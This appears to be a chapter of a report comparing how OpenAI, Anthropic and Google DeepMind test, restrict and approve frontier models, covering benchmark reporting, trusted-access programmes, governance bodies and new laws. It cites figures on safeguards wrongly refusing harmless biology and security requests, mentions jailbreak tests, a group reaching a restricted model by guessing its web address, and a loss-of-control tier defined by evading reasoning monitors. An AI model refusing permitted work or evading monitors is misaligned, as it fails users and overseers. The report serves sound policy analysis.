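Daybreak Blue leaves some restrictions in place. In a separate test of a broader range of cybersecurity requests, Astra with Daybreak Blue access fully completed only 3.5%. OpenAI regards the low figure as a sign that the remaining safeguards work. A vetted defender can therefore use Astra to show that a flaw is dangerous, but not to carry out every kind of attack.

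OpenAI trained Astra to follow a second, stricter set of limits, which it can switch on for higher-risk accounts. Unlike Anthropic's rerouting, this doesn't require another model. OpenAI reviews an account more closely if its activity reaches set risk levels. Most of the review is automated, but staff examine some cases. OpenAI may then add monitoring, tighten the limits, suggest that the user apply for trusted access, or suspend the account.

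Some businesses send requests from thousands of their own customers through a single OpenAI account. They can attach an identifier to each customer's requests, so that OpenAI can restrict one suspicious customer without cutting off the rest. OpenAI still calls account enforcement a coarse tool and expects it to interfere with some valuable defensive work.

### What a benchmark score describes

A published score may come from a version of the model that most customers cannot use. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, but an ordinary customer who asks it to write a proof-of-concept exploit will almost never get one. When OpenAI tried known jailbreaks against Astra with its safeguards on, none produced an attack that counted as a success on the same benchmark.

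Anthropic reports Mythos's cybersecurity scores with the safeguards off. Mythos 5.1 produced working attacks in 98% of attempts on the Firefox test. Anthropic gives no separate result for Fable 5.1, because the classifiers intervened so consistently that its performance nearly matched Opus 4.8's.

For general abilities, the company often tests Fable with its safeguards on, which can lower its score. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a programming benchmark, Fable 5.1 scored 55.8% and Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9%. The two models have identical weights, so the safeguards probably explain most of the difference. When the safeguards intervened during this test, a weaker model finished the task. On OSWorld 2.0, which tests how well a model operates a computer, Fable 5.1 got zero for any task on which the safeguards intervened.

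A developer deciding how dangerous a model is needs scores from tests without safeguards, since someone who steals or jailbreaks the model might get that version, but a company choosing a programming assistant needs scores for the version it will use. Comparing one developer's score without safeguards to another's score with them would be unfair to the second developer, even on the same benchmark.

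### How often safeguards block harmless work

In one of Anthropic's tests, Fable 5.1 refused none of the harmless requests about sensitive subjects sent through the API and 0.34% of those sent in the company's app. But Anthropic ran this test without the additional classifiers it uses in practice, and these cause much of the disruption for biologists and security professionals. The test therefore measured only the model's own refusals and is weak evidence of how often customers are wrongly blocked.

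Anthropic's estimate that Fable 5 rerouted fewer than 5% of sessions includes the classifiers, but it counts correct interventions and mistakes together. The average also hides large differences between users. If biologists accounted for 2% of sessions and Fable rerouted 90% of theirs, those sessions would add only 1.8 percentage points to the overall figure, so Fable could be nearly useless for their work while most customers noticed no problem.

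OpenAI's tests also show a cost. Astra's own training led it to refuse 2.2% of harmless biology requests, twice GPT-5.6 Sol's 1.1%.

Because dangerous requests are rare, even a low error rate can produce more wrongful refusals than correct ones. Suppose that 100 of every 100,000 biology requests are harmful, and that Astra's safeguards perform as they did in SecureBio's test, stopping 82.9% of harmful requests and 4.7% of harmless ones. They would stop 83 harmful requests and about 4,700 harmless ones, a ratio of about 57 harmless requests to each harmful one. The true ratio may be lower, since everyday questions are probably easier to recognise as harmless than test questions. A developer might accept even a ratio of 57 to 1 if one of the 83 harmful requests could have led to a catastrophe.

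### Costs and benefits of restricted access

Trusted access is meant to reduce these mistakes by using information about the person as well as the request. A classifier cannot determine whether someone writing an exploit owns the software, but a vetting team can check where that person works. OpenAI can therefore give defenders access to Daybreak Blue, with its 92% completion rate, without offering the same help to everyone.

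Vetting can also fail if an approved person misuses their access or a criminal steals their login. OpenAI gives individual Daybreak Blue users only standard access unless they turn on stronger account security. Anthropic has already had a failure of this kind. According to *GPT-6 Astra goes critical and OpenAI keeps the key*, members of a Discord group reached an earlier restricted Anthropic model by guessing its web address, helped by a contractor's access.

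Restricting access may also exclude legitimate users. At launch, only US organisations could use Mythos 5.1 directly, although Anthropic was working with the government to expand access. A small software company abroad could face the same attackers as a large American one without the same help. Volunteers who maintain widely used open-source software may find it harder than a large company to prove who they are or what they need.

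The safeguards reduce some customers' privacy. With Fable 5, Anthropic began keeping all business traffic for 30 days to help detect attacks spread across many requests. It later designed a system that keeps this data in storage the customer controls, and let eligible customers use Fable 5.1 without any retention until the system was ready.

For cybersecurity, the benefits of restricting access probably justify it, provided that the people who maintain important software get access. A defender who finds a flaw first can fix it for everyone who uses the product, including people with no access to the model. If everyone got the same abilities at once, attackers could search for flaws before defenders had time to fix them. Restricting access helps less if vetting is slow or attackers can get similar help from another model.

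The balance is different in biology because a new treatment takes years to develop and test, whereas a software company can often distribute a fix within days. That supports stricter limits for the public, but it also makes vetting more important, because those limits most affect the researchers who could develop vaccines and treatments.

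## Who decides, and what counts besides the tests

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind use test results to help decide whether to release a model, but someone still has to judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Competitors, governments and dangers that the company's own rules don't cover can all affect that judgment.

### Who approves a release

| Role | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
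|---|---|---|---|
| Writes the assessment | Staff who test the model and its safeguards | Staff specialists | Not specified |
| Advises | Safety Advisory Group | Other staff and, usually, outside experts | Not specified |
| Decides | Chief executive or a delegate | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Launch Review forum |
| Can step in | Board | Board and Long-Term Benefit Trust, in limited cases | Not specified |

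OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group has more power to prepare decisions than to make them. It approves the company's accounts of how harm could occur and decides whether doubtful cases fall under OpenAI's 2025 framework. However, OpenAI's leaders can act without the group's advice, and the framework states that the group does not have the ability to "filibuster". The leaders also appoint its members for one-year terms and choose its chair.

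The board is a stronger check because it can reverse decisions, and its Safety and Security Committee can review them and demand reports. But a release can go ahead without the board's approval, so the committee has to notice a problem in time. Employees can help by asking for a summary of the test results and the group's recommendation, and by reporting suspected breaches of the framework.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets out a more detailed procedure. Under version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July, staff specialists draft each Risk Report and colleagues look for gaps and weak reasoning. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and what it means for development and release. If a much more capable model appears between reports, the officer makes the final judgement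 on how it changes the assessment.

The Long-Term Benefit Trust is meant to weigh the public's interests alongside those of Anthropic's shareholders. *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long-Term Benefit Trust*, a 2023 forum post, quotes the company's description of the trust as an independent body of five trustees with no financial interest in Anthropic, who would eventually elect most of the company's board.

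The trust has no general veto over releases. The chief executive and the officer normally inform the trust and the board after approving a Risk Report. Both bodies must approve the report only if Anthropic's case for going ahead relies heavily on marginal risk, the argument that its models add little to the danger other companies' models already pose. The trust can also request an outside review, and it must approve the choice of reviewers. Its strongest power is probably its say over who sits on the board, because it can use that in situations the policy does not cover.

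Anthropic's employees can object too. The company has to show the unredacted report to at least 200 of them, and it accepts anonymous complaints about breaches of the policy. If a complaint concerns the officer, employees must be able to send it to at least one board member. The full report may now reach fewer employees. Before July, the policy promised it to all staff with ordinary clearance. Anthropic changed this because it considered some of the information too sensitive to share so widely as the company grew.

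Google DeepMind says much less about its procedure. Its framework requires an "appropriate governance function" to accept the remaining risk before a release, without naming that body. The same body can let a small group of trusted testers use a model that has not had the full capability assessment. Google's *Progress Report* (2026) adds that Google DeepMind's Launch Review forum approves model releases. It also describes an advisory AGI Futures Council, in which senior managers and members of the parent company's board discuss the long-term risks of very advanced AI. Google does not give the council a role in approving individual models.

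### Claude Mythos Preview: stricter than the policy required

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that it would not offer to the public. In tests, the model had found and exploited previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. Anthropic gave access only to partners that maintain important software, and only for cybersecurity.

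None of the model's formal ratings required Anthropic to restrict it. Anthropic judged that the model had crossed neither the threshold for novel weapons nor that for automated research, and that existing protections were enough for known weapons. It expected the risk from novel weapons to stay low even if it released the model to everyone. The policy had no threshold for hacking, the ability that worried the company most. Anthropic confirmed in a footnote to the system card that it did not restrict the model because of the policy's requirements.

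Before letting employees use an early version of the model widely on 24 February, the company also spent 24 hours checking whether it might damage internal systems. The company had never held such a review before.

This case is a good argument for letting a company do more than its rules require. A policy that covers only foreseen dangers will sometimes miss the most urgent one, and Anthropic accepted a commercial cost to deal with it. But leaving the domain without a threshold meant that outsiders could not have predicted that Anthropic would withhold the model, and they had no published standard for what would make a similar model safe to release. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public two months later, outsiders could examine its new safeguards but could not compare them with a requirement in the policy.

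OpenAI used similar discretion in August, when it paused some training before it had formally rated Astra Critical. Fortune reports that the company told journalists its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", although the incident had underlined the urgency. When a decision has several causes, outsiders cannot easily tell how much a rating contributed.

### GPT-5.4 Pro: a version without its own system card

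A model may also go unscrutinized because its developer treats it as a variant of one already tested. OpenAI released GPT-5.4 Thinking and GPT-5.4 Pro on 5 March 2026 but published a system card only for Thinking. The *GPT‑5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) describes Thinking as the company's first general-purpose model with safeguards for High capability in cybersecurity.

*The current SOTA model was released without safety evals* ("SOTA" means state of the art), a post on the forum LessWrong, argued that OpenAI had made a serious omission. To the best of its authors' knowledge, the company had released Pro without any safety evaluations. They thought Pro was probably the best model in the world for many tasks that could contribute to a catastrophe, including biological research and cyberattacks. They later added that the problem went back at least to o3-pro, a 2025 model.

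OpenAI may have run tests even where it published no system card. When it launched o3-pro without a separate card, it explained that o3-pro used the same underlying model as o3 and referred readers to o3's system card. If the same is true of GPT-5.4 Pro, it has the same knowledge as GPT-5.4 and does better because it uses more computing power on each answer.

That explanation is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's rule to test models at their strongest settings. If Pro is the strongest setting, its scores are the ones that matter. With only Thinking's scores, OpenAI would have to estimate how much Pro's extra computing power adds.

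The omission may have made little practical difference in cybersecurity. OpenAI already treated Thinking as High, so finding that Pro was also High would not have added any required safeguards. A separate test would have mattered if Pro had been close to Critical. That now seems unlikely, because OpenAI later rated the newer GPT-5.6 Sol only High, but the company could not have known this in March.

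### What happens if a competitor is less careful

OpenAI's framework allows the company to adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a model with High or Critical capability and without comparable protections. OpenAI first has to confirm rigorously that this has happened. It can then change its requirements in the domain concerned, but only if:

- it judges that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm;
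- it publicly acknowledges the change;
- it keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and shares information to support that claim.

The clause rests on a reasonable point about marginal risk. If OpenAI's safeguards stop 95% of dangerous requests and a competitor's equally capable model stops only 50%, an attacker OpenAI blocks can use the competitor's model instead. OpenAI's stricter safeguards then prevent less harm than they would if its model were the only one available.

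This reasoning becomes dangerous if several companies use it. Under the last condition alone, OpenAI could lower its figure to 51%, and a third developer with the same rule could follow. The least careful company would then set the standard for the whole industry. The condition about overall risk should rule out such a large cut, because attackers would have more models to choose from and more chances to succeed. But OpenAI itself decides whether it has met that condition.

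The duty to acknowledge a change publicly is therefore important. However, OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group also considers the "baseline risk" from other companies' models whenever it assesses whether safeguards are sufficient, and the framework does not separately require the company to announce how much this affected the result.

Google DeepMind has a looser rule on security. It can accept less protection for a model's weights than it recommends if its measures match those that other companies apply to similar models, whereas OpenAI would have to do better than the less careful competitor.

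Anthropic's promises about competitors, by contrast, mostly commit it to more caution. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with a comparable model can make a convincing case that catastrophic risk is contained, it will match or exceed their protections, and delay its own models until it can. If it has a clear lead, it will also delay its models until it can make that case itself. Both promises apply only to models that have crossed its threshold for automated research.

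These conditions are hard to meet. A single careless competitor would release Anthropic from the first promise, and a close competitor would release it from the second. A third promise is easier to trigger. If a competitor adopts a much better protection that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, but will not necessarily delay a model to do so.

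Anthropic can also argue that its models add little to the risk that others create. If it does, it must get approval from the board and the trust, publish a comparison with competitors' capabilities and protections, and describe what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. This makes the argument harder for Anthropic to use than for OpenAI's advisory group, which routinely considers baseline risk.

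### When the government intervenes

In June 2026, the US government changed the release of models from Anthropic and OpenAI, as Lawfare describes in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026). An executive order that month called for a voluntary arrangement giving the government access to the most capable models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaimed any licensing requirement.

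On 12 June, however, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, three days after their launch. Anthropic restored them on 1 July. OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare argues that the voluntary arrangement amounts to a licensing system.

In both cases, access was narrower than the developer's own process had called for. OpenAI's framework allows general release of models rated High, such as GPT-5.6, if they have suitable safeguards. Anthropic had already decided that Fable 5's safeguards were good enough for public release. No one could have predicted either restriction from the companies' ratings alone.

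Unlike outside testers and reviewers, a government can block a release that the developer wants. But the administration has not published a threshold for doing so. In early November it was still refusing to release details of the testing arrangement, according to The Information. Developers therefore cannot design their safeguards to meet the government's standard, and the public cannot check whether officials treat companies equally.

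### What the law requires

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework has to explain how the developer sets its capability thresholds, assesses models against them and chooses protections. The law covers catastrophes that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. It defines the harm to prevent but leaves each developer to decide which capabilities make a model dangerous.

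Like California's law, New York's RAISE Act requires large developers to publish a framework but lets them choose the thresholds and safeguards. Developers must report serious safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025, and it takes effect in January 2027.

The European Union's Code of Practice is a voluntary way for developers to comply with the AI Act's rules on the most capable general-purpose models. The Code gives companies less freedom to choose their risk domains, because signatories have to assess four risks: cyberattacks, loss of control, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. They also have to define their own tiers for these risks and explain how they decide what level is acceptable.

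The Code also requires a "state-of-the-art" framework. METR (2025), which drafted a model framework based on the Code and SB 53, quotes the definition of this term as "the forefront of relevant research, governance, and technology that goes beyond best practice". That definition sets no fixed level, but a company could find a weak threshold hard to defend if others have adopted a stricter one. The European Commission can fine a company that breaks the AI Act's rules up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

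Because these laws leave the details to developers, they can reward vagueness. It is easier to show that a company broke a promise to apply a particular safeguard at a particular threshold than a promise to provide "appropriate" protection. The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex depended on the wording of one requirement in OpenAI's framework, and a lawyer advising OpenAI might reasonably conclude that the next version should contain fewer such requirements. The Code's comparison with best practice gives some protection against vague frameworks, whereas SB 53 relies mainly on public criticism of weak ones.

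### OpenAI's second framework

OpenAI now has two frameworks with different lists of risks. The 2025 Preparedness Framework has three rated domains. The *Frontier Governance Framework*, published on 28 May 2026, has four risk areas and explains how the company complies with SB 53 and the European Code.

| Risk area for legal purposes | Closest rated domain | How the levels compare |
|---|---|---|
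| Cyber offence | Cybersecurity | Tier 2 closely follows High, and Tier 3 matches Critical |
| CBRN | Biological and chemical | Tiers 2 and 3 match High and Critical; nuclear and radiological threats have no levels of their own |
| Loss of control | AI self-improvement, in part | Three tiers based on autonomy, deception and unauthorised action |
| Harmful manipulation | None | No tiers |

OpenAI's newer framework, like SB 53, counts harm as severe from about 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. The 2025 framework set the threshold at thousands of casualties or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Yet the newer framework's upper tiers for hacking and weapons describe almost the same abilities as the 2025 framework's High and Critical tiers.

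A model in Tier 1, the lowest tier, might therefore be able to contribute to a disaster that the law covers. In cybersecurity, a Tier 1 model may give real technical help to attackers who use known methods, for example in coordinated campaigns against several organisations. Such a campaign could plausibly cause $1 billion in damage. OpenAI can still add safeguards to a Tier 1 model, but the tier alone does not indicate that the model needs them.

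The difference is greatest for loss of control. The High threshold in AI self-improvement concerns only how much a model helps OpenAI's researchers. To reach Tier 2 for loss of control, a model must be able to do long, complex work at about the level of a human expert and reliably evade detection, including by monitors that read its reasoning. GPT-6.2 Astra's High rating in self-improvement is evidence about the first ability but not the second, so it does not establish that the model is in Tier 2.

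These tiers let OpenAI describe autonomy and deception, which it left unrated in 2025. However, it calls the tiers exploratory except where they concern self-improvement. Its system cards still use the three older domains, so readers may learn little about where a model falls on the new scale.

OpenAI dropped its persuasion domain in 2025, arguing that society as a whole needed to address many of the problems. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, found this unconvincing, because a need for wider action does not relieve the company of its own responsibility. OpenAI's new framework restores part of the domain as harmful manipulation. This addresses only part of his objection, because OpenAI now lists manipulation as a serious risk but has no threshold for it and prefers to monitor how people use its models after release.

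OpenAI's choice is reasonable for coordinated influence campaigns, which are easier to recognise from the behaviour of many accounts than from a test of one model. It is less suitable for a model that can change one person's beliefs in a private conversation. Monitoring for campaigns might not reveal that ability, and OpenAI could measure it before release, as it did for GPT-4o.

### Do developers grade their own work?

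Developers choose the tests, set the pass marks, rate their own models and decide which safeguards are good enough. They also write the thresholds and can change them. In July, Anthropic specified that a model would not cross its automated-research threshold if overall AI progress was steady or slowing, even if AI tools had made that progress dramatically faster than it would otherwise have been.

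Anthropic said it made the change because the threshold is supposed to detect the start of runaway self-improvement, and steady progress may continue without leading to that. This is a fair reading of the threshold's purpose, and the company admitted that the threshold had been difficult to define. But the change also makes the threshold harder to reach, at a time when Anthropic was finding it difficult to show that its models were below it. The board has to approve such changes in consultation with the trust, but nobody outside the company has to agree.

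Outside testers are a useful check on the facts. SecureBio found a weakness in GPT-6.2 Astra's refusals, and OpenAI corrected it. Irregular's results gave readers reason to interpret Astra's Critical rating more cautiously. But testers depend on the developer for access and time, and the developer decides what to do with their findings.

Reviewers can also examine the company's reasoning, as METR did with Anthropic's Risk Reports. Anthropic's policy requires such reviewers to have no financial interest in the company. But it calls for a full review only if the trust requests one, or if a model has crossed the automated-research threshold and the public report omits information that an outside researcher would need. Anthropic itself judges whether a model has crossed that threshold, so wrongly concluding that it hasn't could also remove the obligation to have someone check that conclusion.

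Anthropic also has to hire an outside organisation about once a year to check whether it followed its main procedures. The reviewers could find that the company published a report late or failed to inform the trust, but they would not establish whether it was right to call a risk low.

*We read every lab's safety plan so you don't have to* (2025), which compares the frameworks of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, quotes an earlier Google DeepMind rule under which bodies such as the company's AGI Safety Council would approve the response to a worrying test result. Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's framework refers only to an unnamed governance function. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* calls the new governance section "thin" and criticises the framework's reliance on internal judgement. Naming a council would tell outsiders whom to hold responsible, though it would not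 guarantee a better decision.

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* covers twelve developers, including Amazon, Microsoft and Nvidia. Its breadth makes it useful for identifying normal practice, which matters more now that European rules refer to the state of the art. But such comparisons quickly become outdated. It lists version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy and version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's, both of which have since been replaced. Such comparisons also cover what companies promise, which may differ from what they do. Reading the frameworks would not reveal the missing card for GPT-5.4 Pro or the decision to withhold Mythos Preview.

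The objection that developers grade themselves is therefore strongest at release. Outsiders can find and publish errors, but usually only a company's own leaders, its board or a government can stop a release. Courts can penalise a company afterwards, and California's lawsuit over the Hugging Face incident may establish how strictly a developer has to follow its own framework. The state sued four months after the incident, when OpenAI had already released a successor to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved.
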